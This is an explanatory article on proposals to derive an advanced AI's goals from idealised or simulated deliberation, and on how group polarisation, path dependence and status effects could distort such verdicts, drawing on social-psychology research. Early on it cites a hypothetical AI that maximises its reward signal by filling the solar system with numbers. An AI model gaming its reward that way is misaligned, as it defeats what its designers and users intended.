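# Polarisation, cascades, conformity and status effects in simulated assemblies of idealised deliberators

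## Why some proposals for AI goals rely on imagined deliberation

An idealised assembly is a hypothetical group of deliberators who know more, reason better or have better motives than actual people do, and whose verdict is to guide the goals of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has the means to convene such a group, but writers on AI safety have returned to the idea since 2004 because it offers a way to give a machine goals that no one yet knows how to write down. In most versions the members talk to one another. Discussion changes what groups conclude, as it does in juries and committees, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the merits of what members said. Idealised members might or might not avoid this problem.

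### The trouble with writing goals down

A powerful AI may pursue the goal its designers specified, which can differ badly from the goal they had in mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an AI whose goal is to maximise reward, given when pleased users press a button, might fill the solar system with ever larger numbers representing its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky, who wrote for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought choosing the goal was easier than designing a framework that would not wipe out humanity by accident. But a project that solved every other problem could still fail by choosing the wrong goal.

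Designers could try to write the right values down directly, as a list of rules or a formula for welfare. The alternative goes by the name of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* the idea takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number:

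*U(w)* = how good a person would judge world *w* to be after idealised reflection.

The AI then looks for the action that maximises the expected value of *U*. Its designers do not have to know *U*, but they do have to define idealised reflection, and the whole approach depends on that definition.

Yudkowsky explained the appeal of imagined deliberation with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition and distinguishes it from his decision, which was to ask for box A. Finding his volition here only requires imagining that he knows one more fact. Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. A Fred who could answer has had years of education. He has faced moral questions that today's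 Fred does not know how to ask, and he may have become smarter along the way. The same education, if it went differently, would produce Freds who wrote different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these Freds as himself. But today's Fred still has wishes that bear on the question. Even if he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want the solar system turned into paperclips.

The extrapolated volition of a person, or of humanity, is what they would want after improvements of this sort. Extrapolating looks easy in the example of the boxes, but in the example of the AI's code it has to include years of learning, and people learn mostly from other people.

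### Humanity growing up together

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should initially carry out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition. In what he called poetic terms, this is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". The deliberators are the AI's models of people. The AI would start from what it knows about each person's mind, possibly from a complete readout of the brain, and predict how that mind would develop.

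Knowing more deals with cases like the boxes. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking smarter, deals with cases like someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way given another week. The clause about being the people we wish we were deals with motives. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

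The remaining clause places Fred among other people. Yudkowsky argued that it would be wrong to model what each person would decide "alone in a padded cell", partly because this would be unrealistic, since people predictably deal with other people and their views develop as they do. He also wanted the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, but thought that some "memetic dynamics", the processes by which ideas spread from mind to mind, might not be worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

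That exception is important, and applying it requires a way to distinguish social forces that make people nicer from those that merely make them agree. Yudkowsky leaves this to the extrapolated volition itself, which is to be extrapolated as we wish it extrapolated. But social forces may also have shaped those wishes. For example, a group that had gradually come to defer to a few of its members might well approve of that deference.

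Interaction between people could also distort the test for acting on the result. The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. If interaction alone made people agree, or made them surer of themselves, measured coherence would rise and the AI would have more licence to act. Under Yudkowsky's safeguards, the AI needs more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out, and if the extrapolation is too unpredictable or self-contradictory, it leaves the matter pending, calls a programmer or shuts down. Because these safeguards respond to disorder, a consistent consensus reached for bad reasons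 would probably not trigger them.

### One person with unlimited computing power

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. He claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

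Christiano's *Formalizing value extrapolation* describes taking an emulation of one person (a brain reproduced in software), putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, including unlimited computing power, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. In the formal version, the person's deliberation ends in a number, and the AI acts to make that number high. In principle, the AI can reason about what the process would produce without running it, just as people can form a view of how a situation would turn out without living through it. Christiano's motive was partly that, with a catastrophe possibly on the way, it made sense to work on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

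The person need not stay alone for long. One reader compared the set-up to locking someone in a box for a century with a moral question, and expected resentment, mental illness and a wrong answer given out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would likely begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with. Its members might be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The proposal would therefore probably end with an assembly whose membership and rules one person had chosen early on.

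One of the other participants in *Formalizing value extrapolation* thought the process could behave chaotically, since early decisions about the environment would shape later ones. Another thought that organising a productive society of emulations while keeping everyone's values from drifting, including the founder's, was "far too hard for one person". Christiano himself granted that values might change, because somebody who finds an apparently infinite computer at their disposal will realise that they are in a hypothetical situation, and may come to think differently about the moral importance of hypothetical people. The verdict therefore depends on choices that the founder makes before doing most of the thinking, though none of this proves that it would be bad.

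### A ghost, alone and in company

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a ghost version of himself that he sometimes consults in imagination. The ghost can leave his body and go anywhere in space and time. It has unlimited time, energy and patience, and it can change a detail of history and watch what follows. But it is not much smarter than Carlsmith, it cannot alter its own mind, and it cannot understand anything that he could not. It talks to nobody and makes no copies of itself.

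Carlsmith trusts the ghost more because of these limits. He can picture it and feels he knows what he is dealing with. It sees other people's lives as vividly as his own, so he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something.

Carlsmith then lifts the restrictions. The ghost may now copy itself and use any technology in a realm of its own. It may talk with any actual or possible people, create new ones, and try out changes to its own mind while its copies watch for signs that something is going wrong. It can build a parliament, a civilisation or a brain the size of a galaxy, and at the end it reports what it values. Carlsmith is less sure of this ghost civilisation. He wonders whether the ghosts would find good ways of cooperating, and whether they could contain ideas that corrupt those exposed to them. Versions that started out almost identical might also end up with very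 different values.

An idealised deliberator has more reason to seek status in company than alone. When a reader asked whether the ghost in Joe Carlsmith's thought experiment inherits his desire for status, Carlsmith answered that it starts out valuing status as much as he does, but stands outside society and cannot gain status in the normal way. He expected its interest in how Joe in particular was faring to fade as it looked at the rest of the world. That is reasonable for a solitary ghost, but a ghost in a civilisation would again have peers to impress, and nothing in the thought experiment removes its desire for status.

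Carlsmith responds by treating the ghosts as advisers. He can root for them, try to see things as they do, and decide for himself how far to follow them once they have become alien to him. An AI that takes its goals from an assembly's verdict can't decide how far to follow it unless its designers build in that option.

### A parliament of moral theories

The moral parliament was first proposed for a different problem, how a person should act when they don't know which moral theory is true. It belongs with the other proposals because it specifies how imagined members reach a joint decision. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, offered it as "a kind of metaphor", worked out with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns to it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

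*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the moral parliament a set of rules. After bargaining, each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Under a lottery even a small bloc matters, so a majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would eventually discover the deception, but a proposal for an imaginary parliament can stipulate that its delegates don't know about it.

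In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 per cent to one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a flat ban on eating pork. If she followed the view she finds most likely, she would have the pie, which she would enjoy most. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, sixty firmly oppose the pie and ten firmly oppose the clams. No one strongly objects to the curry, though few would choose it first. Newberry and Ord think the curry is the most plausible outcome.

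Unlike Yudkowsky's people and Carlsmith's ghosts, each of these delegates represents a theory and bargains on its behalf. Delegates may trade votes, but the rules do not provide for one who comes to think that another theory is right, so effects that work by changing members' minds have little to act on. Majority preferences in the parliament can still form a cycle. Newberry and Ord give a case with three equal blocs in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If such a parliament decided by successive pairwise votes, without bargaining, whichever option came up last would win. The order of the votes would then change the result even with the same members and evidence, which is a form of path dependence.

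Newberry and Ord also concede that fully specifying the rules may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) has since applied bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with conflicting aims reach agreement, to the parliamentary idea.

### What exactly the proposals improve

An idealisation is a specified improvement to deliberators or to their setting, and the proposals mix several kinds. Idealising information means giving people relevant facts that they lack. Idealising reasoning means helping them draw better conclusions from what they know, by making them think faster, remember more or make fewer mistakes. Idealising motives means changing what moves people while they deliberate, for instance by weakening hatred, vanity or the fear of disapproval. Idealising the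 procedure, which can leave the people themselves unchanged, means changing how long they have, who hears whom and in what order, and how they turn many opinions into one verdict.

| Proposal | Who deliberates, and with whom | Idealisations |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | Humankind as the AI models it, in contact with one another | Information, reasoning and motives; procedure in part, through the choice of social dynamics |
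| Christiano's formalisation | An emulation of one person, then whatever community that person creates | Procedure at the start (time and computing power); anything further is up to that person |
| Carlsmith's solitary ghost | One version of Carlsmith, with nobody | Information; procedure, in the form of unlimited time and solitude |
| Carlsmith's ghost civilisation | Copies of the ghost, with one another and with any people they choose | Information and time; anything further is up to the ghosts |
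| The moral parliament | Delegates of moral theories, bargaining with one another | Procedure |

Only Yudkowsky's proposal builds in better motives from the start. Christiano's emulated person and Carlsmith's ghost could improve their motives later, but their existing motives would guide which improvements they chose.

Procedure is also harder to idealise than it looks. A common suggestion is to have many copies of a person argue, vote, trade and bet with one another. Carlsmith complains that people who suggest this rarely say which norms and institutions the copies would have. One can ask for the best ones, but he doubts that anyone can identify them without relying on values, which the exercise was supposed to supply. He compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting method to use the best method to vote on which one to adopt.

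### Who the members are

A simulated assembly is one that someone computes instead of convening. Its members may or may not be idealised, and they could be of three very different kinds.

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith all have in mind modelled people, which are predictions or emulations of human beings. A modelled person keeps all the original's traits, including a wish to be liked and a habit of listening to confident people, except those that an idealisation removes.

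The perfectly rational agents of economic and statistical theory are mathematical constructs. Such an agent holds probabilities, revises them by the rules of probability when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the best expected result. The theorist specifies its preferences. If these don't include a wish for approval, any group effect that remains must have another cause. This makes theoretical agents useful for finding out which effects occur even when reasoning is perfect.

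Language-model agents are programs that run on a language model, a system trained to continue text, most of it written by people. None of the four proposals includes them as members. They matter because they can already debate in ordinary language, and researchers can rerun the same debate with one thing changed, which nobody can yet do with an emulated brain. Their behaviour comes from human writing and from the training their makers add, so they are neither modelled individuals nor the agents described in theory. A finding about one kind of member may not hold for another, so applying it to a different kind requires a reason to think it carries over.

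### What groups do to their members' opinions

Four effects recur in research on human groups. In group polarisation, discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. In an information cascade, each person rationally follows the choices of those who went before, and so stops revealing their own private evidence. People conform when they shift their answers towards those of others, either because those answers are evidence or because disagreement is uncomfortable. A status effect occurs when a member's rank, identity or manner gives them more influence than their knowledge warrants.

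A question posted under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* has already raised the worry that status effects could get into an AI's goals. People's basic norms seem to leave much of their moral outlook open, and the status games around them do a lot to fill it in. Some of those games lead people to want their moral views fixed against further reflection. Extrapolating such people faithfully would preserve the influence of those games.

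For each proposal, one has to ask which idealisation, if any, removes each of the four effects, because the answer may differ between them. More facts might break a cascade without reducing deference to rank, and removing the fear of disapproval would not stop people from following others when doing so is rational. People also change their minds because they hear good arguments, so an effect counts as a distortion only if the verdict changed because of how the group interacted, not because of the reasons or evidence its members exchanged.

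## When a change of opinion counts as a distortion

When a group guesses the number of beans in a jar, anybody can check the guess by counting the beans. If the members discuss their guess and the next one is further from the count, the discussion made them worse at the task, even if it sounded sensible. In the proposals for AI goals, assemblies answer questions such as what the long-term future should contain, and nobody can look up the answers. Where the verdict is supposed to define what is valuable, there is no answer independent of the verdict that the assembly could have missed.

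If whatever the deliberators conclude is right because they concluded it, it is hard to say why anyone should improve them first, or what went wrong when they all followed the first speaker. The philosopher David Enoch explained this problem in 2005, when he used the example of a watch to criticise the view that idealised attitudes make things valuable. People keep a watch charged because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch with a flat battery shows the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and this reason for charging it would disappear. A reader quotes Enoch's passage in the discussion under *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the relevant literature by the writer Gwern.

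The definition of a distortion doesn't mention truth, but applying it requires distinguishing the reasons that members exchanged from other influences. On questions of value, people dispute that distinction as well as the truth. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Perhaps the book is a kind of brainwashing, or perhaps it would show her a more compelling way to live. She would take the second view after reading it, so her later opinion can't settle which view is right.

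### A hundred runs

Suppose a simulated assembly has to decide whether an AI should (verdict A) or should not (verdict B) help people who ask to lose their capacity for grief. Someone runs the assembly 100 times with the same members and the same evidence. Only small things differ, such as who speaks first and which members talk to each other early on. Every run ends unanimously, 60 on A and 40 on B.

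Anyone who saw just one of these runs would find nothing wrong with it, because all the members agree and can probably explain why. A second run would be a poor check, because two runs picked at random give the same verdict about 52 per cent of the time. Five runs would reveal the split more than 90 per cent of the time.

This is path dependence, and Carlsmith thinks it may persist even in people who eventually learn everything. Someone who reads a novel before having a certain experience may end up with very different values from someone who had the experience first, although both end up with the same information. Chance often shapes people's values this way in ordinary life. In his example, a person meets Suzy, who admires the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and has a hospital training post waiting for her. Before long, that person is living in Delaware, reading Seneca and spending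 time with libertarians. Few people would call that person's values mistaken just because the two might never have met. But an AI that took its goals from the assembly would apply the result of one such accident to everyone.

### Would more information bring the runs together?

Perhaps the members did not know enough, and every run would end the same way if they had all the facts. Philosophers have debated a version of this idea for a single person. On a full information account, what is good for someone is what she would want if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Her informed self would want something else for her, and it seems natural to side with that self.

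Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author, showed that his objections also bear on extrapolated volition. One objection is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so she has a different informed self for each moment of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Choosing one moment's self looks arbitrary, combining the selves requires a rule for trading off their views, and the claim that they all agree would need an argument. The hundred runs raise much the same problem, though in Sobel's objection it arises with only one person.

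Sobel also doubted that anyone could collect all the information. He claimed that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser, accustomed to perfection, might decide that the ordinary person was so limited that they would be better off dead.

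Rosati (1995) attacked the idea of a neutral adviser more directly in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Eating the ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, but choosing a life cultivates some sensibilities and stifles others. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

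Rosati's second complaint concerns authority. A person who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't need to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would. She may also hold ideals that conflict with her present motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied to this last point by treating a person's ideals as part of her motives.

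Some of these objections have good replies. Norlin points out that Rosati never shows such an adviser to be impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to accounts that require knowing everything about one's options, so an account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing might escape them. *Against utilitarianism* finds a hidden requirement in Sobel's argument that the adviser never err. Without that requirement, the adviser can have incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself. Similarly, crazy88 and a co-author say that extrapolated volition is a way of finding out what people value, so it can be useful even if it is only roughly right.

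But none of these replies gives a reason to expect the hundred runs to agree. An adviser who has limited information and sometimes errs could easily answer A on one occasion and B on another. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel says that the limitations which idealisation removes help form our capacity to value. If so, removing them may not reveal an existing preference between A and B. Carlsmith notes that anyone who thinks our present knowledge of the world can't tell us what to want for its own sake should expect no more help from complete knowledge.

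### Who is wrong when the runs disagree

A moral realist holds that the answer to the question about grief does not depend on what anyone concludes. If A and B cannot both be right, at least 40 of the assemblies were wrong, and perhaps 60 were. The realist can treat the runs as fallible evidence about the answer, but they are not independent. They share their members and their evidence, and a prejudice that all the members held would push every run the same way. If the runs were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of finding the truth, a split of 60 to 40 would favour A by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which greatly overstates the actual support for A. A hundred runs give a fair idea of what this group tends to conclude, but they all come from one group. The realist can easily define a distortion as anything about the interaction that makes a true verdict less likely,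 but this definition does not make distortions easier to detect.

An idealising subjectivist thinks that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after idealisation. She can't say that the 40 runs got the facts wrong, since on her view there were no independent facts to get wrong. She could declare one run authoritative, but she would have no grounds for picking it. She could also try to combine the runs. In the family of methods that crazy88 and the co-author discuss, many versions of a person, extrapolated along different paths, send members to a parliament that votes and trades. Newberry and Ord's voting rule would give the sixty delegates for A a reason to make concessions to the forty for B. They might agree that the AI should help only people who had waited ten years, an answer that no run had given. The result would still depend on which versions got seats.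 Choosing members at random could lead to what crazy88 and the co-author call "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane.

Or the subjectivist can accept that neither verdict is better. In *Aggregating moral preferences*, Adler (2016) asks what the moral facts would be if idealised advisers still ranked the alternatives differently. One reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggested that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, and that a good theory should leave some such cases open, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some borderline cases open. Carlsmith thinks that subjectivists can tolerate a good deal of such indeterminacy. Presumably all hundred assemblies would reject a plan to devote the future to making helium, so that plan would still be a mistake. Carlsmith would choose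 between A and B himself, treating the assemblies as advisers.

This is a reasonable way to live with a split, but it comes close to ignoring why the split arose. Suppose the assemblies simply followed whoever spoke first. A subjectivist can call that a fault only by appealing to something the members themselves care about, such as their wish to decide on the merits. Most people have that wish, and she is entitled to appeal to it.

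Yudkowsky's proposal contains a rule for such cases that works without settling the dispute about realism. He says there is spread when an extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. For instance, someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events, unknown facts or a calculation too hard to carry out. Spread differs from disagreement. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposition. People disagree in this case, but the spread is small because the AI can predict roughly how they divide. In the hundred runs, nobody disagrees by the end, but the spread is large.

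Where the spread is large, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide rather than guess. Spread also weakens reasons to act more than it weakens warnings against acting. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that we, extrapolated unimaginably far, would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't now understand. Even that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, though it probably justifies protecting the cheesecakes that exist. On this reasoning, a 60 per cent chance of A would not be enough for the AI to start removing people's capacity for grief, but the 40 per cent chance of B might be enough to stop it from doing anything irreversible.

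This is probably the most sensible of the three responses as a guide to action, but it depends on the AI looking at many possible paths. If the AI extrapolated humanity along only one path, it would find perfect coherence and no reason to wait.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticises a later version of the proposal, from 2016, in which extrapolated delegates representing billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. If all the delegates came from a single extrapolation, they could arrive already in agreement, with nothing to negotiate.

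Yudkowsky is also relaxed about some kinds of path dependence. He accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", so long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He adds that a bird chirping at the programmers' window could change the fate of humanity. Being relaxed about this makes sense if all the endpoints are good, but someone has to judge whether they are.

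### Four possible signs of distortion

If an orator could have persuaded the assembly of anything, his success in persuading it of A is no evidence for A. Carlsmith considers a similar criterion, under which persuasion loses legitimacy if it would have worked whatever its content. One could apply this to the hundred runs by having the same member open with a case for A in half the runs and for B in the other half. If the assembly adopted whichever position it heard first, the speech would have worked regardless of its content.

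Carlsmith finds the criterion too narrow. Some messages might take over a mind because of their content, as the egoist novel perhaps does, and nobody could get the same effect with a different conclusion. Suppose the 40 runs for B were those in which someone told a moving story about a widow early on, and no story for A works as well. The story would pass the test, even though someone told it early only by chance. The criterion also catches influences that most people accept. For example, children become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in.

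Another test is to have the same members deliberate again in a different order and see whether they reach the same verdict. The Music Lab experiment did something similar with separate groups of listeners and the same songs. The hundred runs plainly fail this test, which shows that the members and the evidence did not determine the verdict. It doesn't show that anything went badly, because if the cases for A and B are about equally good, small accidents will decide the verdict, and either result may be fine.

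The more serious objection is that a distorted process can be stable. An assembly that always defers to its most admired member may reach the same verdict in any speaking order. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of a person as they become fully informed, whatever precautions they take. Designers could even create stability by accident. If the first speaker decides the outcome, always letting the same supporter of A go first could raise the number of verdicts for A from 60 to 100 without improving the procedure.

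One could instead compare the verdict with members' private opinions. Each member would consider the question alone, with plenty of time and nobody to please, and write down an answer. If a run ended in unanimous support for B but most members privately preferred A, the verdict does not represent even the people who gave it. This is probably the clearest evidence of distortion any of the criteria can provide.

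But it matters when the members write their answers. If they write them before the discussion, they haven't heard the arguments, and a group that could never move beyond its members' first thoughts would have no reason to meet. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this when he rejected extrapolating people as though each decided alone in a padded cell. He also imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Their considered private judgements would have counted against a change that most people now regard as progress. If the members write their answers after the discussion, whatever distorted the group may have changed their private views as well, so in the hundred runs all the members might sincerely believe the verdict they gave.

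The remaining option is to tell the deliberators how they reached their verdict. Those in a run that ended in B would learn that 60 other runs with the same people and evidence ended in A, and that the difference resulted from who spoke first. If they still endorsed B, one might let the verdict stand.

Carlsmith objects that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Anyone who comes out of a process with certain values can approve of the process because it led to those values. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. Members of the A runs and members of the B runs could therefore each approve of how they reached their own view. If a further panel checks their approval, the panel's judgment faces the same problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step, then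 asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, which he compares to a game of naming the largest number.

However, the objection applies only when the members continue to endorse the verdict. If they learn about the other runs and lose confidence in B, their own standards count against the way they reached it. Disclosure is therefore more useful for exposing a bad verdict than for certifying a good one, and so is the comparison with private judgements.

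### A working test

These criteria suggest a more modest test, which does not require knowing whether A or B is right. A shift in a group's verdict is suspect if it varies with features of the process that give no reason for the verdict, such as who spoke first, the seating plan, how loudly someone spoke or the simulation's random seed. None of these bears on whether people should be able to give up grief, but a new argument does. A verdict that changes when someone introduces a new argument is therefore not suspect on that account. The order in which members heard two arguments gives no further reason once they have heard both.

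To apply the test, an experimenter changes one feature and keeps the rest the same, which can reveal distortions that repetition alone would miss. If an assembly agrees with its most admired member in all hundred runs, the results show no sign of a problem. The experimenter could then transfer that admiration to a member with the opposite view, without changing what either of them knows or says. If the assembly switched to the newly admired member's view, its original verdict would be suspect, despite its stability.

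The test still requires a judgement about what counts as a reason, which will sometimes be hard. Admiration for a member may be a sign that she knows more, in which case deferring to her is partly a response to evidence. The test doesn't make the egoist novel any less puzzling, because the novel's content is what persuades people. But supporters of A and supporters of B can agree that the seating plan is irrelevant even if they disagree about grief. A realist can accept the test because an irrelevant feature is a poor guide to the truth, and a subjectivist can accept it if the members want to decide on the merits. A suspect verdict may still be a good one. If moving a supporter of B to the front of the speaking order turned most of the 60 verdicts for A into verdicts for B, that would not be evidence against A, but the assembly's agreement on A would no longer be much evidence for it.

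## Group polarisation

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) called it "a striking empirical regularity" that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean. An assembly that behaved this way could start with a mild preference and give an AI a strong one. The shift is sometimes justified, because people who pool good evidence have reason to become more confident.

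### A shift is different from a split

Suppose four people rate a proposal from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), and their ratings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5. After talking, they all rate it 2. The group has polarised, because its average has moved further from the neutral point, even though its members now agree. People also call a country polarised when it has split into hostile camps. Two people at +3 and two at −3 would be a small example, but their average is 0, so they have no common lean for discussion to strengthen.

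For a group that starts on one side of neutral, the size of the effect is

*P* = *s* × (average after − average before),

where *s* is +1 if the group started above neutral and −1 if it started below. If *P* is positive the group polarised, and if *P* is negative it moderated. In the example, *P* is 0.5.

Sunstein (2009) worried most about enclaves, groups of like-minded people who talk mainly to one another and learn to dismiss everybody else. If supporters and opponents of a proposal meet separately, each group may shift towards a more extreme view, leaving the population more divided. A single assembly that includes everyone has no second group to shift the other way. Its members shift together, and an AI that measured coherence as Yudkowsky proposed would find that agreement had grown.

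### From the risky shift to Colorado

James Stoner, then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across the effect in 1961 while comparing the risks that individuals and groups would accept. He gave male management students twelve imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure job could move to a new company that would pay him better if it survived. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of survival at which he would advise the engineer to move. The students then discussed the dilemmas in small groups and agreed on answers. In 12 of the 13 groups, the agreed answers were generally riskier than members' first answers, and members' private opinions moved the same way.

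Psychologists called this the risky shift, but the name was too narrow, because groups also tended to become more cautious on dilemmas where people started out cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes. French secondary-school students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. They discussed the statements in groups of four until they agreed, then rated them again alone. The students were mildly favourable to de Gaulle at first, averaging about 0.9, and their groups settled at about 1.2. On Americans, the average went from about −0.6 to about −1.0.

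*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment with 63 ordinary citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The largest change was in Colorado Springs, where average support for an international treaty on global warming began close to neutral, at about 5 on a ten-point scale, and fell to about 3.

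In a later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion. This suggests that members were not just exaggerating their views to please the group. The experiment had no mixed groups, so it can't show what would have happened in them.

### Why groups move

One explanation for group polarisation is that members hear persuasive arguments they did not know before. Suppose five people favour a proposal because each knows two arguments for it and one against. If no two of them know the same argument, by the end of the discussion they have all heard ten arguments for and five against. For anyone who simply counts arguments, the margin in favour has grown from one to five. If all five had arrived with the same three arguments, nobody would have learned anything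 and the margin would still be one.

A group that leans one way mostly knows arguments for that side. Sunstein's essay *On a danger of deliberative democracy* describes such a group as having a skewed argument pool. Members who listen carefully will become more convinced, though a different group would have given them different arguments. In this example, that happens even though nobody lies, shows off or, apart from the crude counting, reasons badly.

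Social comparison can polarise a group without any arguments. A man thinks of himself as keener on gun control than most people, then joins a group whose members are at least as keen. If he keeps his old position, he will seem lukewarm to them and perhaps to himself, so he moves to a stronger one. When several members do this, the group's average shifts in the same direction.

Experimenters can separate the effects of persuasive arguments and social comparison by letting people hear arguments without learning who holds which position, or learn positions without hearing arguments. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Daniel Isenberg combined 33 independent effects from 21 published articles and found support for both mechanisms. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. If these figures carried over to an idealised assembly,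 members who did not care how they compared with others would still be subject to the stronger mechanism, persuasive arguments.

Sunstein adds that people become more confident when they learn that others share their view, and that confident people tend to take more extreme positions. He cites experiments reported by Robert Baron and colleagues in 1996, in which people's views became more extreme simply because they learned that others agreed. This could be vanity, but it could also be sensible, since another person's agreement is often evidence.

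Sunstein used these mechanisms to explain, among other things, feuds, one-sided news audiences, ethnic conflict and support for terrorism. Studies of a few strangers in a room can't establish most of these explanations, although the mechanisms would plausibly be stronger among people who share an identity and meet for years. His main remedy is to expose people to arguments they are not inclined to accept. He also defends some enclaves, because low-status people often keep quiet in mixed company, and he accepts that a more extreme view may be better.

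In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade studied mock juries deciding how severely to punish a company. When jurors rated the punishment on a scale of severity, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary group polarisation. When they set an amount in dollars, discussion raised awards, and in 27 per cent of cases the jury's award was at least as high as the highest that any member had chosen alone. The researchers think it is inherently easier to argue that a company deserves to pay more than to argue for mercy towards it.

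A dollar scale has no neutral point, so a formula that depends on a neutral point will not detect this upward drift. The same problem would arise if an assembly were asked how much of the world's wealth an AI should set aside for future generations. If arguments for more are easier to make than arguments for less, the amount could rise whichever way the members leaned at first.

### Groups that did not polarise

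Deliberative Polls provide the largest body of contrary evidence. The organisers draw a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and assign them at random to small moderated groups. Participants can question a panel of experts. They record their opinions anonymously before and after, and the organisers do not ask them to agree on anything.

Across twenty-one such events, 372 groups discussed a total of 139 policy issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the midpoint. Groups polarised in only 45 per cent of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The average participant's opinion moved by about 0.2, so a refusal to change their minds does not explain these results.

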